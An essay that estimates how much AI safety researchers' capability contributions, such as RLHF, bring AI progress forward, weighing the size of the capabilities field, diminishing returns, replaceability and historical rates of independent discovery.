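# How much safety researchers' capability contributions speed up AI, given the size of the capabilities field

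## What is being estimated, and why it matters to safety researchers

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some of this research also makes AI systems better at ordinary work. For example, a training method that gets a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully removes some unwanted behaviour and also makes the chatbot a better product. Safety researchers disagree about how much these side effects speed up AI development overall, and whether the effect is big enough to influence what anyone should work on.

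The disagreement matters when a researcher is choosing a project. Suppose she has an idea for training language models to act on what users mean instead of what they literally type. She expects it to make the models safer and companies to adopt it because customers will like the result. If better products bring more money and people into AI, and dangerous systems then arrive sooner, that is a reason not to pursue the project. But so many people are already trying to make language models more useful that her contribution may be too small to affect her decision.

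A capability contribution is work that makes AI systems more able or more useful in general, whatever its author intended. A capability externality is a capability contribution that arises as a side effect of safety research. The counterfactual impact of a contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Time saved expresses that difference in days or weeks, as how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives because of the contribution.

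### How companies build a language model

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of their development. Workers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model, which is a network of simple connected units, goes through this text and predicts what comes next. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal of information and can continue almost any text plausibly. A base model makes a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

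Further training, or post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce its own answers and reward the good ones. People rate the answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them instead. Developers then add other software, such as filters for harmful content and web search tools. With enough of these tools, a model can work as an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions.

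Much safety research concerns these later stages, which have also become more important to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements used to come mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining, but since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A safety method for post-training therefore applies to a stage where developers are finding many of their gains, which makes a large externality easier to imagine. But it probably also means that more capability researchers are working on that stage and could find the method themselves.

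### How safety research comes to improve capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains capability externalities by comparing two ways to raise a model's score on a safety measure. A researcher can build a model that scores better on safety but is otherwise no more capable, or she can build a more capable model that scores better because capable models tend to. The paper's example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. More accurate ordinary image-recognition models are generally also better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher who only raised accuracy would improve her safety score without adding anything to what normal progress would have delivered.

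Other safety goals overlap with capabilities in less obvious ways. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Greater accuracy makes a model more capable, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty. Training a model on people's preferences among summaries or pieces of code raises a similar difficulty, because people prefer the work of a smarter model. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Researchers have found that pretraining, which makes models more accurate, also makes them more robust.

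The definition of a capability contribution covers both a model's ability and its usefulness, and one can increase without much change in the other. A base model may have the knowledge to answer a question but seldom give a helpful answer. Training it to give helpful answers adds little to what it could do in principle, but may add a lot to what customers will pay for it.

Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who had managed OpenAI's alignment team (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). In *AMA*, a public question session in 2021, somebody asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. He listed five possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible. The last was that alignment techniques had hastened the arrival of catastrophically risky AI, either because nobody could build high-impact systems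 without them or because the prospect of systems that developers could benefit from had encouraged more development.

### The safety community and the capabilities field

The safety community consists of people whose main work is reducing severe risks from AI. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. He listed organisations and guessed how many full-time staff each had on safety. The capabilities field is everyone whose work makes AI systems better, including most researchers and engineers at AI companies and much of academic machine learning.

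Safety and capabilities research overlap most visibly inside the companies. McAleese's technical list includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about one in seven of the technical total. They often work on the same model as colleagues whose job is to make it more capable. A useful method can pass from one team to the other without anyone publishing it.

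Counting by organisation also misses some people who do safety research. In reply to a critical comment, McAleese agreed that his figures leave out, for example, a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on benchmarks and part on new alignment methods. The commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, added that some academics work almost entirely on safety but don't use the label. An older forum essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, described the safety groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, as small even beside a single academic subfield. It also noted that capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety work. The purpose of a piece of work is therefore a better guide for estimating externalities than the job title of the person who did it.

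### Why earlier arrival counts as a cost

*Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the philosopher's view that a discovery makes a piece of information available earlier. The date hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it matters a great deal for questions about AI safety, because the answers are useful only if people have them before they build the dangerous system. Anything that brings that system forward leaves less time to find them. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika judge safety research by whether it improves safety relative to capability, and want safety researchers to avoid capability externalities where they can.

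If a project brings dangerous capability forward by one week, 600 technical safety researchers each lose a week, or about eleven and a half years of one person's work in total. By this rough calculation, an average year of work by one of those researchers is a net gain only if it brings dangerous capability forward by less than a six-hundredth of a year, or about fifteen hours. The calculation treats every week of safety work as equally valuable, which is certainly wrong. McAleese found the number of technical safety researchers growing by about 21% a year, so more work would be lost in a week at the end than in a week now. Still, the calculation explains why people argue over speed-ups of days. A speed-up too small to notice in the history of AI could cancel out a year of unremarkable safety research, while an unusually valuable project could be worthwhile despite a much larger one.

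Christiano makes the same comparison in terms of shares. He said that even if he worked full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but he is a much larger part of the work that people would regret losing if the field went faster. He was comfortable with that balance unless alignment work wasn't really helping much.

Not everyone thinks it is bad for AI to arrive sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the standpoint of people already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A reader persuaded by this might count some of the time saved as a benefit, but the estimate of how many days a contribution saves would stay the same.

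### Two senses of being replaceable

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same thing anyway, or something as good. People use the word for two different situations, and an argument may hold in only one of them.

If a researcher turns down a job on a company's training team, the company hires the next candidate and loses only the difference in skill between them. But if a researcher has an idea that nobody else has had, an equally skilled person in her post might not come up with it. The loss of her idea would then matter according to how long it would take somebody, anywhere, to find it and put it to use. A person can therefore be easy to replace in a post but hard to replace as the source of a particular idea. The reverse can also happen, as when someone working alone on a problem that nobody else would fund publishes a result that three other groups were about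 to reach by a different route.

Both kinds of replacement change the rest of the world. Grace gives the example in *Superintelligence 29* of someone solving a mathematical question. The answer comes somewhat earlier, and whoever would have found it later does something else, which another person might otherwise have done.

Christiano argued that work others would eventually have done still matters if it makes things happen sooner and in a different way, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. He was replying to a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his essay about his own work on human feedback. The commenter had argued that developing RLHF for the sake of safety must have been neutral overall if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capability. By that reasoning,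 Christiano said, scaling up language models would make no difference to the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do), since somebody would have done it eventually for other reasons.

His answer seems right, and it applies to both the good and the harm a method does. If a safety researcher's method would have appeared six months later without her, she brought forward its benefits to both safety and capability by six months. She cannot discount the harm because someone else would have developed the method, yet take full credit for the good. But the two effects may not be equally large. Six extra months with a method might be worth a lot to people studying its failures and very little to a company that has no product to use it in yet.

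### The two positions

The small-share argument is that safety researchers add little to AI progress because they are a small fraction of the people producing it. Christiano gives two further reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*: safety researchers are not trying to accelerate the field, and effort has diminishing returns when many people work on the same thing at once. He allows that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

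In the 2021 question session, a participant took the opposing position. They replied to Christiano that if the safety community is broadly right about AI risk, it is probably right about some important things that the rest of the field has wrong, so its members might contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field would. The participant thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine-learning researchers, but granted that his overall point still stood. On this view, insights about agents or learning from human feedback might have gone undiscovered for a long time without safety researchers.

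Several quantities determine whether the time saved is hours or months. One is the safety community's share of the effort behind AI progress. Another is the rediscovery lag, the time until someone else would have found and used the same idea. A third is the dependence share, the fraction of overall AI progress during the lag that needed the idea. Even with a long lag, an idea saves little time if hardly any progress needed it. Multiplying the lag by the dependence share gives a first estimate of the time saved. If others would have found an idea a year later, and a twentieth of that year's progress depended on it, the idea saves about eighteen days.

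That figure can be too low, because a contribution may help a company launch a successful product, which may then attract investment and competitors that speed up work unrelated to the original idea. It can also be too high, because the effect of an early advance may fade. When one input to AI lags behind the others, unused potential builds up (an overhang), and developers can exploit it quickly once that input catches up. If the field would have caught up this way without the contribution, an initial lead of several months could shrink to a few days by the time AI becomes dangerous.

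## The argument from the small share of people and effort

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano bases his small-share argument on three premises: there are few safety researchers, they aren't trying to accelerate AI, and simultaneous effort has diminishing returns.

The argument fits a more general view that Christiano gave in the 2021 question session. He was sceptical that people can change the world a huge amount incidentally, because changing it a lot usually takes a lot of effort. He thought many people who worried about the side effects of well-meant work were making a large quantitative error. He expected a different result for someone seeking political power or undermining other people's plans, and he was sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better. If even his full-time work on advancing AI would have been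 a small part of the effort, the side effects of safety research should be a small part too, unless safety researchers are much more productive than other people in the field.

### Counting the two fields

At the growth rate in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers would have grown to about 730 by 2026. The true number is probably higher. One reader noticed that his figures for past years were well above those he published in 2022, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. McAleese replied that part of the difference came from a simpler method, which counts each organisation's current staff for every year since its founding. That weakens the inference, but other readers also thought his numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low.

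Capabilities researchers are harder to count, because it isn't obvious who belongs. The widest definition includes all of machine learning. A rough estimate from around 2020 put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000, so 600 safety researchers would be less than 1% of that number. Safety's share of research papers is larger. A language model classified 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, as AI safety, up from 0.3% at the main conferences in 2019. But only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to an established safety organisation or funder, so the safety community's own share is nearer 1%. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside that community.

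A narrower definition counts only the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500 when it planned to grow to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Before OpenAI's expansion, the two companies' headcounts add up to about 10,000, or about 17 people for every technical safety researcher anywhere. But many of these employees sell products or run offices. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's headcount includes many support staff, while the figures for Google's AI division may leave out their counterparts.

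The narrowest definition includes only the teams that train frontier models. Companies generally don't publish the size of these teams. If three companies each had 1,000 people on them, the 85 safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would be equivalent to about 3% of the total. The teams used to be much smaller. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT, has 31 authors, so one safety-minded person on that project was also about 3% of the group.

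The companies are growing faster than the safety community. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows 2-fold each year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. If safety research grows by 21% while a company doubles, the ratio of safety researchers to that company's staff falls by about 40% in a year. The first premise was therefore weaker in 2020 than it is now. Safety researchers developed RLHF between 2017 and 2020, so an estimate for RLHF should be based on the size of the field at that time, when it was smaller.

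### From shares to hours

The three premises fit into a simple formula. Suppose L researchers of equal ability make progress at a rate proportional to L^λ, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if λ were 1, but would raise it by only about 41% if λ were 0.5, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

Now remove an amount of effort s, measured in average full-time capabilities researchers. The rate becomes proportional to (L − s)^λ, and if s is small compared with L, this is approximately

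L^λ × (1 − λs/L).

The field has slowed by a fraction λs/L. After Y years it is behind by that fraction of Y, so the contribution saved about

λ × (s/L) × Y years.

In a field of 10,000 people with a λ of 0.5, one average researcher speeds up progress by one part in 20,000. Over four years, or about 35,000 hours, her work brings AI forward by about an hour and three-quarters. Someone as productive as sixty average researchers brings it forward by about four days.

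Christiano's first premise makes s/L small, his second reduces s, and his third puts λ below 1. If a tenth of a safety researcher's work has any value for capabilities, her s is 0.1, and four years of her work advance capabilities by about ten minutes. Six hundred such researchers together advance capabilities by about four days over the same period.

The answer is very sensitive to the choice of L:

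| Who counts as the field | People (L) | Technical safety researchers per 100 people in the field | Time saved by one average researcher in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | about 100,000 | 0.6 | 11 minutes |
| All staff of OpenAI and Anthropic | about 10,000 | 6 | 1¾ hours |
| Teams training frontier models (assumed size) | 3,000 | 20 | 6 hours |

The right row depends on the contribution. If a researcher finds a better way to train a chatbot after pretraining, counting academics in computer vision or robotics makes her effect look too small, because most of them would never have found it. Some people would shrink the field further, arguing that for years hardly anyone else took AGI seriously.

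Even six hours of speedup in four years is little compared with the good that an average safety researcher might do. The rough calculation in the previous section put her break-even point at about fifteen hours of speedup per year of work, or nearly two and a half days over four years. She would stay well below that if all her work were as useful to capabilities as an average capabilities researcher's. The researcher worth sixty would exceed it, unless her safety work was also nearly twice as valuable as the average. So the small-share argument works well for a typical safety researcher, but someone with reason to think she is exceptional at advancing capabilities can't rely on it.

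### Diminishing returns to research

The exponent λ comes from the economics of growth. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones modelled the production of new ideas as depending on the number of researchers raised to the power λ, which is at most 1. He allowed λ to be below 1 because when more people search for ideas at the same time, more of them find the same ones, and the duplicates add nothing.

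Jones used a second exponent, easily confused with λ, for how past discoveries affect the difficulty of finding new ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule as it had in the early 1970s. That could happen without any duplication if the easy improvements had run out. The effect of removing one researcher today depends on λ, which can't be read directly from a long-run trend in the number of researchers.

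Economists have tried to estimate something close to λ by comparing companies' patents with their research spending. *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2018) drew on that literature and used a value of 0.5. Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, and spending isn't the same as headcount, so 0.5 is only a reasonable guess here. The result depends less on this guess than on the others. With 10,000 researchers and four years, a λ of 0.2 gives 42 minutes for an average researcher, and a λ of 1 gives three and a half hours.

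Whether duplication applies to the researcher in question matters more. Duplication reduces the value of adding another person to work that many others are already doing. Someone who pursues an idea that nobody else is considering duplicates very little, so a λ estimated for the whole field would understate what she adds, though she may add nothing, because most neglected ideas don't work. The third premise therefore accurately describes a safety researcher who joins a crowded area, such as improving the data for chatbot training, but is less accurate for one who opens a new area.

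### Unequal researchers

The formula measures effort in average researchers, but some researchers produce far more than others. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of scientists who had written n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every hundred who had written one paper, about one had written ten. Contributions to AI may be even more uneven. If a hundred of the field's 10,000 people accounted for half of its progress, each of them would be worth fifty average researchers.

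In that case the safety community's share of the headcount hardly matters. If five of the hundred were safety researchers, those five would account for 2.5% of all progress, whether the community had 600 members or 6,000. Christiano guessed that he was among the top hundred people accelerating AI between 2017 and 2020, so the group could plausibly include safety researchers. But skewed productivity makes the estimate less certain in both directions, since a small community could easily contain none of the top hundred. It doesn't by itself show that safety researchers have more influence than their numbers suggest.

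The premise about aims also fits some people much better than others. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, argues that safety researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the previous decade. One of its examples is Dario Amodei, a lead author of the influential safety paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3's training to 10,000 chips, partly because he thought better safety research needed more capable models. Christiano conceded something similar in the discussion of his own essay. He thought the main argument that safety-minded people had done harm was based on their involvement in training language models, not on RLHF.

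A person who spends his days scaling up a language model is doing capabilities work whatever his motives, and his s may be well above 1. The second premise can't apply to him. It applies to people who choose projects for reasons other than capability, and even then only loosely, because they may choose the same project they would have chosen for capability. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, observed in a comment on *What just happened?* that many of the most visible problems with AI products are alignment problems. He thinks it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will make AI more commercial. A researcher who fixes one of those problems may improve the product as much as a colleague who set out to improve it, although Marks also thinks that companies compete much more on how intelligent their models are.

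### Computing power as another bottleneck

Researchers also need chips. If a company's chips are all in use, a new researcher has to wait or take computing time from a colleague. If she takes it and her experiments are as useful as the ones he would have run, she adds only what she contributes outside those experiments, such as advice or better analysis of results. A shortage of chips therefore lowers λ, and with it the effect of an average researcher.

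A shortage of chips makes an extra person's work less valuable, but it can make some discoveries more valuable. A method that trains an equally good model with half the computing power is like a doubling of everyone's chips, which is worth most when chips are scarce. The shortage also means that people who work on the supply of chips are contributing to AI progress and arguably belong in L. OpenAI, for instance, was advertising 21 jobs related to custom chips when Epoch AI looked at its vacancies.

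*What just happened?* warns about arguments of this kind. Ngo thinks that people in AI safety tend to defend speeding up whichever input they work on by assuming that some other input will hold progress back. The limiting factor then becomes "whatever some safety person hasn't decided to work on yet". Someone who improves algorithms can point to the shortage of chips, while someone who invests in chips can point to the shortage of good algorithms. Both can be right that their own input makes no difference only if some third thing limits progress. Anyone who discounts the effect of her own work because of a bottleneck should therefore be able to say what the bottleneck is and why it will last.

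### Posts that somebody else would fill

Somebody would often replace a researcher who left, but the calculation so far has assumed that nobody would. If a company can hire only a fixed number of people and its next candidate is 90% as productive as she is, the company loses a tenth of an average researcher's output when she declines the job. With 10,000 people in the field and a λ of 0.5, her four years in the post then save about ten minutes instead of an hour and three-quarters.

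But her effect depends on what the next candidate would otherwise have done. If he would have designed bridges, her taking the job keeps him out of AI, and ten minutes is about right. If he would have taken a similar job at another AI company, that company now gets him, or somebody further down its own list. If the industry is short of qualified people, some post may stay empty without her, and she adds something like one full researcher to the field. A plan like OpenAI's, which would have required about 12 new employees a day, makes it unlikely that a refusal would leave an ordinary post empty for long, but it also suggests that money wasn't what limited the company's hiring.

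In his comment, Marks made a related point about "applied" alignment work, which improves a company's products and makes them more valuable commercially. He wrote that this work "often funges with capabilities work", since the company can move researchers who are not mainly motivated by safety onto it. For example, if a safety researcher refused to spend a year making a chatbot follow instructions better, the company would assign a capabilities researcher to the problem, and customers would get much the same chatbot.

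This reduces her responsibility for the chatbot, but she still affected capabilities, because doing the work freed the capabilities researcher to do something else for the company. Her net contribution is roughly what he achieved with that year. If he is average, her s is about 1 and the formula gives a small number, however profitable the chatbot became. For routine work at a large company, the right way to apply replaceability seems to be to ignore the commercial value of the particular improvement but still count her as one more member of the capabilities staff.

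The reasoning depends on who the replacements are. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT told themselves that someone else would launch such a product if they didn't. He objects that the main candidates were also researchers nominally motivated by alignment, who were justifying their own work in the same way. If ten safety-minded people are each ready to take a post, each can truthfully say that refusing it would change almost nothing. But if all ten refused, the company might have to wait or hire someone much less able, so their combined effect may be considerable.

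### Whether individual effects have to add up

A similar puzzle came up in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the effects in Habryka's account seemed to add up to far more than the total variation to be explained. OpenAI's existence, leadership decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, had presumably mattered too. He wrote that all these sources had to add up to 100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100,000%.

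Habryka tried to show that there was enough variance in AI investment. He guessed that total investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. The variation due to products would then be $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. He thought this a plausible share for the most successful AI product up to then. Much of the disagreement turned out to be about what counted as investment. Christiano answered that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining it, and that he would probably accept an increase of 2–5% in the total.

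Another comment in the exchange defended Habryka's figure mathematically. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't add up to the size of the total effect. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of a swing. If the standard deviation of investment is $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Adding the sizes of those effects would give $1,000 billion, ten times the typical swing, but some causes push investment up while others push it down, so they largely cancel out.

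Christiano's objection, as he first put it, was therefore too strict, because many events can each have a noticeable effect without contradicting arithmetic. But this correction helps critics of the small-share argument less than it may seem to. In the example, each cause is responsible for a tenth of the typical swing, but $10 billion is still only 2–5% of Habryka's total. Similarly, if 10,000 researchers contribute independently, one person's good or bad luck might be a hundredth of the typical swing in the field's progress, but that whole swing could be tiny compared with the progress itself. Variances help explain why a year went better or worse than expected, whereas the time a researcher saves depends on how much slower the field would have been without her.

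Another commenter gave a simpler reason why effects need not add up. Suppose two people found a successful company, and neither would have done it without the other. Each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so their impacts add up to twice what they achieved. The commenter suggested that investment in AI might be like this, if Google would have held back without OpenAI's early work on RLHF and would also have held back under different leadership.

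Individual counterfactual impacts can also add up to too little. If two groups independently make the same discovery on the same day, neither has any counterfactual impact, although the discovery is real. The share formula gives an intermediate result when λ is 0.5. Each of L researchers then has an effect equal to 0.5/L of their joint progress, so their individual effects add up to half of it. Counterfactual impacts add up to less than the joint progress when people can substitute for one another, and to more when they need one another.

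One way to make the credit add up is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. It gives each founder credit for half the company. That may be a fair division, but a founder deciding whether to leave should consider the loss of the whole company, because leaving would cause it. Similarly, a safety researcher choosing a project should ask what would change if she alone chose differently. A funder or community setting a policy for a hundred researchers should ask what would change if all of them did, and can't find out by adding up a hundred individual estimates.

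Christiano's objection is still a useful check. Anyone who attributes a year of acceleration to each of twenty events in a decade should be able to explain why those events depended on one another, since independent accelerations would add up to twenty years. Christiano traced his disagreement with Habryka to a persistent difference in outlook. He tends to think that fundamentals such as better hardware matter more, while Habryka tends to see technology as more contingent and random. In the founders example, this difference is about whether another partner would have appeared. If one would have appeared six months later, neither founder was indispensable, and each brought the company forward by six months. Christiano suggested describing ChatGPT's effect in the same way, by how much investment it brought forward and by how long.

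## How soon someone else finds the same idea

Christiano's suggestion of measuring how long ChatGPT brought investment forward also works for a single idea. As before, a first estimate is

time saved ≈ rediscovery lag × dependence share.

If someone else would have found an idea a year later, and the idea accounts for 2% of the field's progress during that year, then without it the field would have ended the year 2% of a year behind, or about a week. With a lag of five years and the same share of progress over that period, the difference is about five weeks.

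| Rediscovery lag | Dependence share 0.5% | Dependence share 2% | Dependence share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 hours | 2 days | 9 days |
| 1 year | 2 days | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 5 years | 9 days | 5 weeks | 6 months |

This formula doesn't include the number of people in the field. The head-count estimate for an average researcher in a field of 10,000 was an hour and three-quarters saved over four years. An idea with a one-year lag and a 2% share saves about a hundred times as much. Both figures can be right, because most researchers never have an idea like that.

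The share of progress that depends on an idea is easy to overestimate. If 20% of a year's progress used a method, but the next-best method would have delivered 90% of those gains, only 2% of the year's progress depended on it. The share also tends to be small at first, while few people have adopted the idea, so it should be averaged over the whole period before someone else would have found it.

### Whether anyone else is looking

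Suppose n other people are working on the same question, and each has a small chance h of finding a particular idea in a given year. The average wait until one of them finds it is about 1/(nh) years. With ten people who each have a 5% chance, the wait is two years. With a hundred, it is about ten weeks.

A larger field shortens the wait only if more people work on the same question. If the field grows from 10,000 people to 20,000 and all the newcomers work on other questions, the wait is still two years. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) described discoveries as virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. People who appeal to the size of the AI field often assume that enough researchers are working on the same problem.

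However, n can change quickly. Once a product shows that customers will pay for something, n may go from ten to several hundred within months. An idea for improving chatbots probably would have had a much longer lag in 2018 than in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular.

### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

Several people have often made the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Merton concluded that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need a special explanation, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Lemley wrote in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost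 every significant new technology was invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. He added that the exceptions often came from an accident or a failed experiment.

A list of duplicates proves that duplication happens, but it can't show how often, because the compilers left out everything else. One way around this is to look at how many discoverers each case had. If successful discoverers turn up independently and at random, with an average of one per possible discovery, the Poisson distribution gives these proportions:

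- 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer
- 37% have one
- 18% have two
- 8% have three or more.

The proportions depend only on the average number of discoverers per discovery. If the average is one, three times as many discoveries have two discoverers as have three. Someone who knows only that ratio can therefore work out the average, and from it the number of discoveries that one person made or that everybody missed.

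In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that a Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in the Merton and Ogburn–Thomas lists. Unlike Merton, he concluded from the model that many possible discoveries are never made, so progress is largely indeterminate. In a later analysis of 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors, he found most support for chance as the explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

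In the example with an average of one discoverer per idea, if a successful discoverer had done something else, there is a 63% chance that at least one other person would have succeeded. That is far from certain, even though more than 40% of the discoveries made have more than one discoverer. But the model assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find. If a few popular problems attract ten successful people each and most attract hardly any, lists of multiple discoveries consist mainly of the popular ones, and an average estimated from those lists is too high for the other problems.

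### How often rivals publish first

A better method is to start with all the projects in a field and count how many had a rival. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% said somebody had published their results first at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of this happening at some point during a project was about 2.5%. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of the new technical terms that lasted first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers probably shared an author. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

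Structural biology offers the best data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database before publication. The database usually keeps a structure secret for two to six months, so its records show when two teams finished the same work without knowing about each other. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of 67,297 projects. It also surveyed 822 researchers on the chance that a rival would publish first between submission and publication. Their average guess was 27%, while the rate in the data was 3%.

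A researcher who feels replaceable because several other groups must be about to publish her idea may be right, but researchers who determine protein structures overestimated their risk of being beaten to publication ninefold. Their work should be especially prone to duplication, because each structure has essentially one right answer and everyone can see which structures are still missing.

Clancy used these rates to estimate roughly how often ideas are rediscovered. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54–67%. The result depends heavily on the period the 2–3% covers. Hill and Stein's 3% covers the few months between submission and publication. If that is four months, the yearly chance is about 9%, and the chance that nobody has published after 20 years falls to about 16%. But the 3% is an average, and it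 might combine a few proteins that several teams are racing for with a great many that no second team is working on. Most proteins would then wait much longer for a second team to publish. These data can't give a typical lag for science, let alone for AI, but they give reason to doubt that somebody is always a few months behind.

### Important ideas

Important problems attract more researchers. Clancy reports that in the protein data, the most popular group of related structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Stein (2021) found that researchers competed more over structures that looked more promising in advance, and completed them faster. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10% instead of 2–3%, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the core of knowledge is fairly secure, and that the ideas most at risk of being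 missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are found.

The rates are much higher for major inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important, and looked for other people who had described, attempted or achieved the same thing. He found parallel efforts for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The list includes some inventions whose value people recognised only later, such as electrical induction, so he doubts that such ideas are at much risk of being missed. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't count them separately.

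However, a second inventor may come decades after the first. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the patent office on the same day. But Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently unaware of earlier attempts. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926 that he almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948. Potter counts all of these as multiples, so the list mixes gaps of hours with gaps of decades and is of limited use to a safety researcher worried about speeding up AI by a few weeks.

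### Ideas that only one person found

A discovery with only one recorded discoverer might still have been made by someone else soon afterward. Once a result is published, other researchers stop looking for it and work on something else, and inventors check existing patents before they spend money. The historical record therefore doesn't show whether a rival would have made the same discovery six weeks later or sixty years later.

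Merton could therefore regard a discovery made by one person as one that others would also have made if its publication hadn't interrupted them. But this makes his hypothesis almost impossible to refute, because single discoveries don't count against it even though multiple discoveries count in its favour. There is also no record of ideas that nobody has had.

The best evidence comes from cases where rivals couldn't learn of the first discovery. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that others later made many of the same discoveries. Ideas that AI safety researchers have withheld offer a similar test.

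Wars have separated whole scientific communities. Clancy describes research finding that the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% during the First World War. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects as the war went on. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed areas that their American colleagues largely neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

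These cases suggest that some lags last for decades even among many able people. But Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas didn't obviously transform the quality of mathematics as a whole. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the other side, or mathematicians on both sides had found them. Or perhaps each side had useful ideas the other lacked but made about as much progress without them, which would mean a long lag and a small dependence share.

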